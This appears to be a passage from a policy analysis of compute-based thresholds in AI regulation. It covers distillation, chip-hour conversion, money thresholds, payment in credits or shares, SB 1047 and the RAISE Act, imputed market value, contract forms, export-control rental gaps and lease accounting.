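The final guidelines match the Forum's position on distillation. A developer could train a teacher model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, keep it in-house and release a student trained with 9 × 10^24. The student is below the threshold, and the teacher may not be covered either, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before they go on the market. The rule on synthetic data catches some of these cases. If the teacher also generated ten trillion tokens for the student, as in the earlier example, the student's total would rise to about 1.7 × 10^25. The European Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, but it would first have to learn about the model.

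The Commission has better reasons for its other exclusions. It excludes failed experiments because they are difficult to assign to one model, and recomputation because it doesn't make a model more capable. It also excludes safety testing, so developers don't get closer to the threshold by testing more. Training a model to refuse criminal requests does count, because it changes the model's parameters. Casper and colleagues would exempt this training if it added no capability, but it uses so little compute that checking doesn't seem worth the effort.

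Most of these disputes disappear if the threshold applies to compute purchases instead of models. Teacher models, failed runs, synthetic data and inference all use chip-hours, and someone has to supply those chip-hours no matter how many of them the developer later attributes to a particular model.

### Compute as a proxy for capability

A more basic objection is that compute may be a poor guide to what a model can do. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, made this case in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Pistillo and Villalobos quote her point that many techniques "dramatically improve performance" without adding to training FLOP. They also quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who warned that a threshold encourages companies to get models below it without necessarily making them less dangerous. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, raised a similar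 doubt when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept a compute threshold. SB 53 also has a $500 million revenue test for "large" developers, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, agree that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and becomes a worse one as algorithms improve. They defend it as an "initial filter" because an authority can measure compute cheaply and estimate it before training starts, but can't test a model's capabilities until the model exists. Crossing the threshold should therefore lead to notification and closer study, and the results should determine which safety measures the developer needs.

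This is a good answer for a reporting duty, where covering too much does little harm. It is less convincing for dangerous models trained with little compute, because the filter misses models below the threshold. Heim and Koessler argue that compute thresholds are hard to circumvent because using less compute generally produces a weaker model. But that relationship holds for a given architecture and training algorithm, and distillation changes the training method.

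Heim and Koessler also recommend counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually used about 1% as much. Excluding a small robotics model, the highest figure they knew of was about 14%. Those figures date from 2024, and the argument weakens if developers use a larger share of compute for later training. They report that improvements after pre-training can have the same effect as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. If a technique has that effect but uses only 1% more compute, counting the extra 1% would hardly make the total a better guide to capability. Better accounting can close the distillation gap, but an authority would have to test the model itself to detect these improvements.

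A fixed threshold also covers more models over time. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year, so the largest runs grow tenfold roughly every 20 months. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos found about 20 models above 10^25 FLOP and none known to be above 10^26. Raising the threshold would limit the number of reports, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it. The Commission can already adjust the European threshold.

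### Converting chip-hours into operations

A cloud provider's bills show chip-hours, but the provider usually can't see how many operations the chips performed or why. Customers run their own software on the rented machines, so the provider would have to inspect their programs and data to find out. Power use gives some idea of how hard the chips worked, but it doesn't reliably show whether they were training a model, answering questions or simulating the weather. Heim and Koessler list outside verification among the advantages of compute thresholds, and a provider can at least confirm an upper limit on operations by multiplying chip-hours by the chips' peak speed.

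An operations threshold on purchases therefore needs a conversion rule that uses only what the provider knows:

Deemed FLOP = chip-hours × 3,600 × (TPP ÷ 16) × 10^12 × fixed utilisation

Dividing TPP by 16 gives the chip's speed in 16-bit terms, so the customer's choice of number format doesn't affect the count. At a fixed utilisation of 40%, one H100 chip-hour counts as about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP, and the 10^26 threshold equals about 70 million chip-hours. The 90-day rental, at 21.6 million chip-hours, would fall well below it. If the rule instead assumed 8-bit arithmetic at full speed, the threshold would equal about 14 million chip-hours, and the same rental would exceed it.

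The fixed rate will be wrong for almost every customer. The deemed figure is a fifth too low if actual utilisation is 50%, and far too high if the chips sit idle. But every provider will calculate the same figure from the same invoice, and a customer can't avoid a report by claiming poor utilisation. Since the rate is the same for everyone, a drafter could leave it out and set the threshold directly in chip-hours, adjusted for TPP.

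When a customer buys a model's output instead of chip time, the provider can estimate the operations used by multiplying the number of tokens by twice the number of active parameters in the model. The customer usually can't, because outsiders often don't know how much compute a closed model uses, as Casper and colleagues note.

The rule should label the deemed figure "compute supplied", because the figure does not measure training. A company that rents 70 million H100 chip-hours to answer customers' questions would report 10^26 FLOP without having trained anything.

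## Thresholds set in money, and payment in credits, shares or services

Every buyer and seller of compute already keeps records in money. A provider keeps each invoice for its accounts and tax return, the customer keeps a copy, and auditors can compare the two without knowing a chip's TPP or estimating utilisation. A money threshold also works for customers who buy a finished training job or a model's answers and never learn how many chips it took. Heim and Koessler list as an advantage of training compute that it rises in proportion to cost, so rules based on it fall mainly on developers with large budgets. A threshold in dollars spares small companies more directly, because it measures spending itself.

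Money is a poor basis for a threshold because the parties can change the price of a deal more easily than anything else in it. Ten thousand H100s can do the same amount of computation in 90 days whatever the customer pays for them.

### What an invoice can leave out

At $2.74 per chip-hour, the 90-day rental costs $59.2 million. Suppose a law requires a report whenever a provider bills a customer $50 million or more for compute. A 16% discount, which a customer of this size might well negotiate, cuts the bill to $49.7 million, and the provider no longer has to report the rental.

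Bundles have a similar effect. A provider might sell the rental together with storage and engineering support for $70 million, and list $45 million of that as compute. The split may be honest, since there is no single correct way to divide a joint price, but it determines whether the law applies. Accountants divide the total in proportion to what each part would cost alone. If the rental would cost $59.2 million alone and the storage and support $20 million, the compute share is 70 × 59.2 ÷ 79.2, or about $52 million.

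Prices between affiliates are even less constrained. A company that owns both data centres and an AI laboratory can charge the laboratory whatever it likes, because the money stays in the group. The bill would be $19.4 million at an internal price of $0.90 per chip-hour, and zero if the company charged nothing.

When a customer uses free credits, whether a threshold applies can depend on which line of the invoice the law refers to. A customer holding $60 million in credits would receive an invoice for $59.2 million of usage, less $59.2 million in credits, with nothing due. A threshold on "amounts charged" might cover this rental, but one on "amounts paid" would not.

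The market price of compute also changes, even when the parties do nothing unusual, so a fixed dollar threshold doesn't correspond to a fixed quantity of compute. Over the long run, better chips make each operation cheaper, so $50 million buys more compute and the threshold becomes looser. In the short run, the price can rise, as H100 rents did in 2026, which makes the threshold tighter.

### Deals paid for in credits, shares and revenue

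Payment form, meaning what the buyer gives in return for compute, varies widely among the largest AI companies. In January 2025, US Federal Trade Commission staff published a report on the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. The cloud companies had invested billions of dollars and received equity and certain rights to a share of revenue, and the developers had committed to spending a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud services.

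A cash-billing test would count the full amount of a cloud company's investment in a developer if the developer received cash and used it to pay its cloud bills. It would count nothing if the company provided credits instead, even though the developer would get the same compute.

AMD and OpenAI announced a different arrangement in October 2025, in which the seller gives shares to the buyer. OpenAI agreed to deploy AMD chips drawing up to six gigawatts of power, and AMD gave OpenAI a warrant (a right to buy shares at a set price) for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI would earn this right in stages as it deployed the chips and other conditions were met, including targets for AMD's share price. A test based on invoices would count the full price of the chips, while one based on the seller's reported revenue would count less, because accountants generally treat shares given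 to a customer as a reduction in the price.

A month earlier, Nvidia and OpenAI had announced a letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI deployed at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Commentators called such deals circular, because part of the investment could return to the chip maker as purchases. This circularity matters to investors who want to know how much demand is real, but a cash-billing test still counts the purchases, because each one produces an invoice wherever the money came from.

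A threshold set in money is harder to apply to revenue shares. If a provider supplied the 90-day rental in return for 5% of the developer's sales over the next four years, it would bill nothing during the 90 days. The later payments would depend on those sales and would fall in different reporting periods from the compute they paid for. A developer could also pay in services, such as building AI features into the provider's software, perhaps with no money changing hands.

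These deals have ordinary commercial explanations. A young developer needs compute before it has revenue, and a chip maker wants a large customer committed to its products. No US law then in force required anyone to report compute once the bill passed a certain amount, so the companies had no such threshold to avoid. The deals matter to a drafter because they show that cash is only one of the common ways to pay for compute.

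### Cost clauses in California and New York

Two state legislatures have written compute cost into AI bills, and both based it on market prices instead of what the developer paid. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), usually called SB 1047, applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. The developer had to calculate the cost from "the average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training", so a discount or a gift of credits did not lower the calculated cost.

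The cost clause was a late addition to SB 1047. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, by the blogger thezvi, recounts that an earlier version covered a model if it crossed 10^26 operations or was expected to match the abilities of a model that would have crossed that line in 2024. The amended version required both 10^26 operations and a cost of $100 million. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) explains that critics had expected the original test to cover far more than the leading models once compute became cheaper.

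SB 1047 would have covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. On H100s at 16 bits and 40% utilisation, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours, which cost $192 million at $2.74 per chip-hour. At 8 bits, the run takes about 35 million chip-hours and costs $96 million, so the bill would not have applied. At the median advertised price of $3.53, the 8-bit run costs $124 million and the bill would have applied. The California Legislature left the price to be "reasonably assessed by the developer", so developers would have chosen it themselves.

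The bill also had a state agency update the operations threshold every year, but not the dollar amount, which would have risen with consumer prices. Lowering the operations threshold to 10^25 would have had little effect because of the $100 million condition. At the October 2026 price, a 16-bit run of 10^25 operations costs about $19 million, and the condition would have excluded every run below about 5.2 × 10^25 operations.

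SB 1047 used market prices for penalties too. A developer whose violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have owed up to 10% of the market cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30% for a later violation. For the $192 million run, that comes to about $19 million and $58 million. Basing penalties on market value prevents a developer that trained on free credits from arguing that 10% of nothing is nothing. (The bill also required operators of large clusters to record a customer's "means and source of payment", down to the card number or cryptocurrency wallet, but only to help identify the customer.)

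New York's RAISE Act began with a similar test. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined compute cost as "the cost incurred to pay for compute used in the final training run" and required the developer to calculate it from "average published market prices of cloud compute in the United States" when training started.

The New York wording is more precise than California's because it refers to "published" prices, which an official can look up. It is weaker in that "final training run" omits failed runs and earlier stages, and "cost incurred to pay for" lets a developer with free credits argue that it incurred no cost. The reference to market prices should defeat that argument, but "the market value of the compute used" would have been safer.

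New York also covered smaller models distilled from a frontier model, if their own compute cost exceeded $5 million. But the duties fell only on a "large developer", defined as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on training such models. Any developer with an ordinary frontier model had already spent more than $100 million, so the total mattered only for companies that made only distilled models. At $6 million per model, such a company would have had no duties until it had trained its 17th.

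Almost none of this remains in the law. According to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), the text that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December 2025 still contained the cost tests, but she and the legislature's leaders had agreed to replace them. New York State Senate bill S8828 did this by repealing the whole article and inserting a new one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that the bill became law.

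| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | RAISE Act as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26, including fine-tuning |
| Money | Training compute worth over $100 million | Final training run worth over $100 million | Revenue over $500 million, for the heavier duties |
| Price used | Average market price of cloud compute | Average published US price of cloud compute | None |
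| Models built from other models | Fine-tuning with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, worth over $10 million | Distillation worth over $5 million | No separate cost test |

Secondary sources are unreliable on New York's compute-cost threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes the law's scope in terms of $100 million in compute spending, which matched the text just signed. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (July 2026) still attributes a $100 million compute-cost test to New York, although the amended text contains none.

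### Imputed market value, step by step

Imputed market value is the price a deal would have had between unrelated parties paying cash. California and New York both relied on the idea without explaining how to calculate it. For rented compute the core of it is one multiplication:

Imputed market value = chip-hours × market price per chip-hour

Most of the work lies in choosing the price, and a rule could set it out in five steps.

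1. **Describe what the provider supplied.** The description needs the type of chip, the number of chips and hours, the network between them, and whether the provider could interrupt the service.
2. **Find comparable compute.** The comparison should use the same chip over a similar term. Prices for single hours on demand and for five-year commitments are both poor guides to a 90-day rental.
3. **Take the price from a source that the rule names.** If the parties can choose their own source, they will sometimes choose the one that keeps them below the threshold.
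4. **Use the value of what the buyer gave only if steps 2 and 3 fail.** Credits count at the price of the compute they pay for. Shares and services need a valuation.
5. **Fix the date.** Signing is the best choice for a rule meant to give early warning.

The fourth step reverses the order that accountants follow. Under IFRS 15 and ASC 606, the international and US standards on revenue from customers, a seller that receives something other than cash measures it at fair value. Only if the seller cannot reasonably estimate that value does it use the normal selling price of what it supplied. Accountants start with the payment because they want to know what the seller earned. A reporting authority wants to know how much compute the seller supplied, so it should start with the compute, which is usually easier to value than shares in a private company.

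Under IFRS 13, fair value is roughly the price a seller would receive for an asset in an orderly deal between market participants on a given date. Accountants rank the evidence for it in three levels. Quoted prices for identical items in an active market come first, then other observable evidence, such as prices for similar items, and finally the company's own assumptions. A compute rule can use the same ranking. For a 90-day H100 rental, a published index for rentals of that length would be good evidence, an index for one-year H100 rentals would be usable with an adjustment, and the provider's internal estimate would be a last resort.

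The valuation date matters most when a developer pays in shares. If shares worth $59 million at signing lose half their value before the chips become available, the payment exceeds $50 million only if it is valued at signing. ASC 606 uses the value at the start of the contract, while IFRS 15 does not specify a date. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act used the start of training. That date suits a rule about models but comes too late for a rule about purchases, because a developer may sign for capacity long before using it.

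A provider should report the higher of the imputed value and the amount it billed before credits. A customer may pay more than the index price for a better network or earlier delivery, and the actual price is then better evidence of value.

### The same rental paid for in four ways

In each of the four cases below, the developer obtains 21.6 million chip-hours, the market price is $2.74 per chip-hour and the threshold is $50 million.

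In the first case, the developer pays the full price. The provider bills $59.2 million, which is also the imputed value, and reports the deal under either test.

In the second, the provider gives a 60% discount because it wants a well-known customer, and bills $23.7 million. The accounting standards don't add the discount back, because it is real and the seller has earned only the amount billed. The imputed value is still $59.2 million.

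In the third deal, the developer is a private company and pays with 2% of its shares. Investors valued the company at $2 billion in its last funding round, so the shares are worth $40 million on paper, and perhaps less because a small stake in a private company is hard to sell. A rule based on the payment's value would miss this deal.

In the fourth, the provider has just opened a data centre and lets the developer use it free for 90 days in return for finding faults. A free trial of this size would be unusual. The provider bills nothing, and fault-finding has no obvious market price.

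| Payment | Cash billed | Value of what the buyer gave | Imputed market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cash price | $59.2 million | $59.2 million | $59.2 million |
| 60% discount | $23.7 million | $23.7 million | $59.2 million |
| Shares | $0 | About $40 million | $59.2 million |
| Free trial | $0 | Unclear | $59.2 million |

At a $50 million threshold, the cash-billing test and the test based on what the buyer gave would each identify only the first deal, while a test based on imputed market value would identify all four. The market-value test also doesn't require finding out why the provider was generous.

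### Thin markets and disputed prices

The imputed figure is only as reliable as the price used to calculate it, and compute prices are not very reliable. For October 2026, the two measures of H100 rents are $2.74 per chip-hour for transactions and $3.53 for advertised prices, which is 29% higher. At the first price, $50 million buys 18.2 million chip-hours, and at the second it buys 14.2 million. A provider with a rental of 16 million chip-hours could therefore defend a value above or below $50 million.

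Advertised prices are easy to check, but large customers may pay less. Transaction prices are closer to what people pay, but somebody has to collect them from companies that would rather keep them private. In a thin market, one large deal can also move the average. If the index includes the deal being valued, the parties have some influence over the price used to determine whether they must report.

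When only one company rents out a certain chip, that company sets the market price and can change it. A new chip may have no price history. One solution is to price such chips by speed. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824 and rents for $2.74 an hour, or about 17 cents per 1,000 TPP. At that rate, a new chip with a TPP of 40,000 would count as $6.93 an hour. This probably overstates the price, since new chips tend to offer more speed for the money, but a rough published figure is better than arguing over every case.

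It seems best for the authority to publish its own price table each quarter and make it binding for reporting. A provider that disagrees could attach its own estimate to the report, and would lose little by having to file. The table would be too crude for a tax, where a 29% error costs somebody money. Casper and colleagues compare estimates of cost and compute to fair value in accounting, and suggest that regulators publish approved methods and tolerable margins of error. A price table would do this for the most troublesome estimate.

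### Revenue and research spending

New York ended up avoiding valuing compute. Under the amended RAISE Act, the heavier duties fall on developers of frontier models that, "together with" their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Morrison Foerster describes this threshold as identical to the one in California's SB 53. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) sets the same threshold. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

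Revenue appears in a company's accounts, and a developer cannot reduce it by getting a discount on compute. But it measures what a company sells, not the compute it obtains. A new laboratory with $2 billion in cloud credits and no product could train a model above 10^26 operations and still not be "large". In New York and Illinois it would have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about the model, but not a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The test also takes effect late, since a company whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2026 does not become large until January 2027.

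The affiliate rule solves part of this problem. A laboratory owned by a big cloud company is treated as large from the start, because the group's revenue counts. But New York and Illinois define affiliates by control, so the revenue of a minority investor without control does not count, even if that investor supplies all the laboratory's compute.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate developers instead of models. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They also mention a trigger based on compute spending alone, and versions that require meeting either threshold or both.

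Their argument starts from OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, the same month as the veto of SB 1047. o1 improved on earlier models largely through reinforcement learning and longer computation for each answer. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models at coding, although it almost certainly used too little training compute for SB 1047 to apply. They also list questions that legislators would have to settle in advance to count training compute, such as how to treat a model that goes on learning after release. The list of companies at the frontier, by contrast, changes slowly and is easy to follow. They add that some dangers don't come from any particular model. A developer might let a foreign government steal an important algorithm, or fail to notice a saboteur among its staff.

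This argument is persuasive for deciding who should have safety duties, but less so for a compute-reporting rule, where the authority wants to know about large amounts of compute in anyone's hands, including companies it has never heard of. The sample clause also depends on what a developer "has spent", so credits and shares raise the same problem as they do under a cash-billing test, and it does not specify whose spending counts when several companies in a group share the work. A drafter could still use the $1 billion line by requiring every developer above it to report all the compute it obtains, however it pays. For those developers, the authority would no longer have to rely on the valuation of each deal.

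### Separate triggers for cost and compute

Casper and colleagues give two reasons for letting a cost threshold and a compute threshold each trigger the duty on its own. First, a developer can trade cost for compute, so a project can look small by whichever measure the law uses. For example, paying people to write text costs more than generating it with a model, but avoids the large amount of compute that generation takes. Second, each measure can serve as a check on the other. A developer that buys answers from another company's model may not know how much compute went into them, but the invoice shows what they cost.

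The first reason applies to the total cost of developing a model but has little bearing on compute purchases, because a compute-reporting rule would not count payments to writers. The second reason applies fully to compute purchases.

The imputed market value of a chip rental, however, is chip-hours multiplied by a price, so it adds no information to a count of chip-hours, and the price introduces errors. If rents rose by another 35%, the $50 million threshold would be reached at 13.5 million H100 chip-hours instead of 18.2 million, even though the risk had not changed. Where the provider knows the chip-hours, it is simpler to set the threshold in chip-hours, adjusted for TPP. The 90-day rental would exceed a threshold of 18.2 million chip-hours in all four payment cases, and no price table would be needed.

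A money trigger is worth adding for deals in which nobody can readily state the chip-hours, such as bundles and purchases of a model's output. It should count the value of the compute before discounts and credits. It should be joined to the compute test with "or", so that it catches purchases the compute test misses. California and New York joined their cost and compute tests with "and", so a model could avoid coverage by falling below the cost threshold alone, much as Nvidia's A800 avoided export controls by falling below the link-speed threshold.

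Free access to a model is still hard to value when there is no invoice and no record of which chips were used. The obvious starting point is the provider's own price list. If the provider charges other customers $10 per million tokens and gives this customer six trillion tokens, the imputed value is $60 million, and the provider has to report.

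## Buying, leasing, renting and outsourcing: how contract form changes what is reported

A developer can also fall outside a threshold, on purpose or by accident, because of the kind of contract it signs. The form of the contract determines who owns the chips, who decides how they are used and when payment is due. For example, a developer that wants exclusive use of 10,000 H100s for three years, or about 263 million chip-hours, can get it in at least eight ways. A rule about companies that "purchase" or "possess" chips covers only some of them.

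### Eight contracts for the same compute

In a **purchase**, the developer owns the chips, decides what runs on them and pays around the time of delivery. It can keep them in rented space in someone else's data centre, an arrangement called co-location. The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom* cites an estimate by the French bank Natixis that 84% of South-East Asia's data centres work this way. A co-location landlord has no chips of its own to report, but it knows who its tenants are.

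Under a **lease**, a finance company owns the chips. The developer pays rent, usually monthly, and decides what to run on them. In a finance lease, the developer takes on most of the risks and benefits of ownership and may keep the chips at the end for a nominal price. In an operating lease, the owner takes them back while they still have some value.

**Special-purpose company.** Investors set up a company solely to own these chips. The company borrows most of the money to buy them, then leases them to the developer. The developer pays over several years and decides what the chips run, but may own no shares in the company.

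**Cloud rental.** The provider owns and maintains the machines. The customer chooses the programs and usually pays afterwards for the chip-hours it has used.

Under a **reserved-capacity** contract, the provider sets aside, say, 10,000 chips for an agreed period. If the contract has a take-or-pay clause, the customer pays for a minimum amount whether it uses the chips or not. Providers that borrow to buy chips have good reason to want such a clause. The Business Times mentions a cost model in which a mostly debt-funded cluster of Nvidia B200s must be rented out about 80% of the time to cover its monthly costs. If a rule counts only hours used, a developer that reserves 10,000 chips and leaves half of them idle looks the same as one that reserves 5,000 and uses them all.

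**Option.** The developer pays a fee now for the right to demand the chips later at an agreed price. Until it exercises that right, it does not control the chips, and the provider can rent them to others.

In a **managed training service**, the developer hands over its data and a description of the model it wants, and the provider trains the model and bills for the finished job. The provider owns and operates all the computing infrastructure, but it trains the model for the developer's purposes.

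In a **joint venture**, two or more companies fund a new company that buys the chips, and each then contracts for a share of the compute. The venture owns the chips, but its contracts determine who directs their work. A company's shareholding can therefore differ greatly from its use of the chips. For example, a developer with 20% of the shares might use all 10,000 chips, but a rule that divided them by ownership would attribute only 2,000 to it.

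The table shows whether each of four common wordings covers the deal between the developer and its supplier. It leaves out any separate report the supplier must file on its own chips.

| Contract | "Purchase" | "Acquire" | "Possess" | "Provide access" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Yes | Yes | Yes, from delivery | No |
| Finance lease | Unclear | Probably | If the developer houses the chips | Yes |
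| Operating lease | No | Unclear | If the developer houses the chips | Yes |
| Lease from a special-purpose company | No | Unclear | If the developer houses the chips | Yes |
| Cloud rental | No | Unclear | No | Yes |
| Reserved capacity | No | Unclear | No | Yes, once access begins |
| Option | No | Not before exercise | No | Not before exercise |
| Managed training service | No | No | No | Only with "to or for" |
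| Joint venture | No | Unclear | Unclear | If the venture supplies the developer |

"Provide access" covers the most contract forms, but it misses developers that buy their own chips, because nobody provides them with access. A rule with only this wording would leave out some of the largest holders of compute. The 2024 BIS reporting proposal instead referred to acquiring a cluster or coming into possession of one, which describes owning well but fits renting badly. A drafter therefore needs one verb for companies that hold chips and another for companies that supply compute to others.

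The word "for" also matters in the November 2026 export rule, which, according to the National Law Review, covers data centres that provide access "to or for" certain companies. A managed training service arguably never gives its customer access to a chip, but it uses chips for the customer.

Options and reservations also raise the question of when the duty to report should begin. In November 2026, Chinese AI companies were trying to lock in capacity at overseas data centres before the new US rule arrived, according to a Reuters report cited in The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). If the duty begins at first access, an authority will learn of such agreements only when the chips come into use. If it begins at signing, the provider should list unexercised options separately, because the customer has not yet obtained that compute and may never do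 so.

### The rental gap in export controls

US export controls are the clearest real example of a rule that depended on contract form. In October 2008, a company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) whether the export regulations applied to cloud computing, then a new business. BIS (2009) replied in an advisory opinion dated 13 January that they did not, because the provider shipped nothing to the user. The provider did not become an exporter when customers sent their results abroad, and it did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. BIS made an exception for providers that knew their service would directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work.

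One existing rule did cover remote use. Under a licence exception for computers, nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria could not access the exported machines, either physically or "computationally". The company argued that a cloud service draws on many machines at once, so nobody could tell which of them a given user had reached. BIS accepted this and decided that the restriction did not apply where access to individual systems could not be distinguished. The restriction failed because it was tied to particular machines.

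BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended the reasoning. Under the opinion, a foreign customer who uses software on a US server without downloading it has not received an export of that software, even if the customer is a government body.

Neither opinion was about AI chips. The 2009 letter concerned customers who stored data or ran "pre-determined programs", and BIS warned that different facts might lead to different obligations. But when the United States restricted shipments of AI chips in 2022, the reasoning in those opinions still left renting the chips unrestricted. Outside experts did not think the October 2023 rule had changed this, although BIS now suggests it did. Two months after the rule, Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, told BIS that the controls did not stop Chinese entities from using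 restricted chips through cloud providers.

Heim and Egan recommended identity checks on customers above a compute threshold, restrictions on specific companies of concern, and six-monthly figures on the compute contracted to each region. They did not want a general ban on renting, because a cloud provider can cut off a customer at any time, while a seller cannot cut off access to a chip after export. Providers also already record each customer's compute for billing. The same reasoning applies well to a reporting rule, since rental is easier to monitor than ownership once the rule covers it.

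Few data centres name their tenants, so it is uncertain how much compute Chinese companies obtained this way. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimated in October 2026 that remote access would supply about a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of the year. News reports of its figures differ slightly. The Business Times gives 23% for 2026 and 32% for 2027, while UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*, relaying Deutsche Welle, gives 24% and 31%. These figures all come from the same organisation, so they don't confirm one another.

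In late November 2026, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* used its own model to estimate the share at about a fifth. For compute suited to training the most advanced models, the estimate was a third, equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s. ChinaTalk calls its numbers illustrative, and they depend heavily on the model, since its April estimate was more than a third of all Chinese compute. Even the lowest of these estimates is far too large for a threshold to leave out. ChinaTalk also mentions Oracle's reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent, which Oracle cancelled in early November after US officials raised concerns.

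Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the November 2026 rule considerably narrows the 2009 position but does not on its face overturn it.

### From numerical cut-offs to a test of control

Accountants faced a similar problem decades earlier. A company that borrows to buy a machine shows the machine and the debt on its balance sheet, the statement of what it owns and owes. If it leases the same machine, its financial position may be almost identical, but older US rules could let it keep the lease off the balance sheet.

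Those rules, from 1976, treated a lease like a purchase if it met any of four tests. Two concerned whether the customer would end up owning the asset, or could buy it at a bargain price. The other two were numerical:

- The lease lasted at least 75% of the asset's expected economic life.
- The present value of the minimum payments was at least 90% of the asset's fair value.

Suppose a developer leases chips worth $300 million with an expected life of five years. The cut-offs are a lease term of 45 months and payments with a present value (what future payments are worth today, after allowing for interest) of $270 million. A 44-month lease with payments worth $269 million today, and no right to keep the chips, would fall below both. A 45-month lease would have put the chips and the debt on the developer's balance sheet.

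Companies wrote leases this way. Staff at the SEC, the US securities regulator, examined the filings of the 100 largest companies and 100 chosen at random, and reported in June 2005 that lease terms clustered just short of the "bright lines" in the accounting rules. Extrapolating to all active US-listed companies, they estimated that balance sheets omitted about $1.25 trillion in committed future payments under operating leases.

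That total is not discounted to present value, and it includes ordinary leases that nobody designed around the cut-offs, such as a five-year lease on a shop. The companies also disclosed the payments in the notes to their accounts. The total measures how much the rule left out, and only part of it was avoidance. The clustering is better evidence that people were aiming for the cut-offs. The staff recommended reconsidering the lease rules.

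The replacements, IFRS 16 internationally and ASC 842 in the United States, took effect for large listed companies in 2019. Under both, a contract contains a lease if it gives the customer control over the use of an identified asset for a period in return for payment. Accountants work through three questions:

1. Is there an identified asset, such as a particular machine?
2. Does the customer get substantially all the economic benefit of using it during the period?
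3. Does the customer decide how and for what purpose it is used?

If all three answers are yes, the customer normally records a right to use the asset and a debt for the rent it has committed to pay. US accountants may still use 75% and 90% as guides when classifying a lease, but the classification mainly affects when the expense appears. Both kinds of lease go on the balance sheet, so moving the end date by a month no longer keeps the debt off it.

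### The control test applied to a GPU reservation

Suppose a provider reserves 10,000 H100s for a developer for three years. The contract lists the servers by serial number, and the provider may replace them only if they fail. Nobody else may use them, and the developer chooses which models to train. The contract contains a lease because the chips are identified, the developer gets all the benefit from them, and the developer directs their use. The provider's staff maintain the machines, but that doesn't give the provider control over what the chips compute.

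Now suppose the provider promises "10,000 H100s in our eastern region" but keeps the right to move the developer's work to other machines. If the provider can do this throughout the three years and would gain more from moving the work than the move would cost, accountants call the substitution right substantive. The contract then has no identified asset, so it is a service contract rather than a lease. The developer still gets 263 million chip-hours, but it records the cost as it receives the service.

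To guard against sham clauses, accountants don't count a right to swap machines for repairs or upgrades, and a customer that can't readily tell whether a substitution right is substantive must assume that it isn't. But a large cloud provider often has a genuine commercial reason to move work between machines, so the gap exists even when everyone is honest. BIS left much the same gap in 2009, when it would not apply an access restriction to machines that nobody could tell apart.

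Sharing a cluster has a similar effect. If a developer may use any 10,000 of a cluster's 16,000 chips at a time, it has 62.5% of the capacity. Accountants treat a share of capacity as an identified asset only if it is physically distinct or amounts to substantially all of the capacity. This share is not an identified asset, because it isn't tied to particular chips and 62.5% is well short of substantially all.

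A managed training service usually fails the test for another reason. The developer specifies the model it wants, but the provider decides which chips to use, when to run them and what else to run on them. Excluding the service makes sense in accounting, which aims to record debts, because the customer has bought a result. But an authority interested in compute still needs to know about the training run.

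Other parts of the standards also make balance sheets an unreliable measure of compute. Companies can leave out leases of 12 months or less, so the 90-day rental need not appear even if it meets the definition of a lease. A longer lease enters the balance sheet only when the asset becomes available, which may be long after signing. If the developer pays only for hours used, with no minimum, those future payments aren't recorded as debt.

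A compute rule can keep the idea of control and drop the requirement for an identified asset. It would count a provider's obligation to supply the capacity of 10,000 H100s, regardless of which H100s the provider uses. For managed services, the rule can refer to the beneficial user, the person or company for whose purposes the compute is used, whoever signed the contract. Both changes would be awkward in accounting because companies would have to record many ordinary service contracts as debts, but a reporting rule would not have this problem.

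### AI debt outside the balance sheet

Companies still use off-balance-sheet finance despite the control test, and AI data centres are now a prominent example. In *Financing the AI boom*, a 2026 Bank for International Settlements bulletin, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees expect the scale of AI investment to make companies rely less on their own cash flow and more on borrowing, increasingly from lenders outside the banking system.

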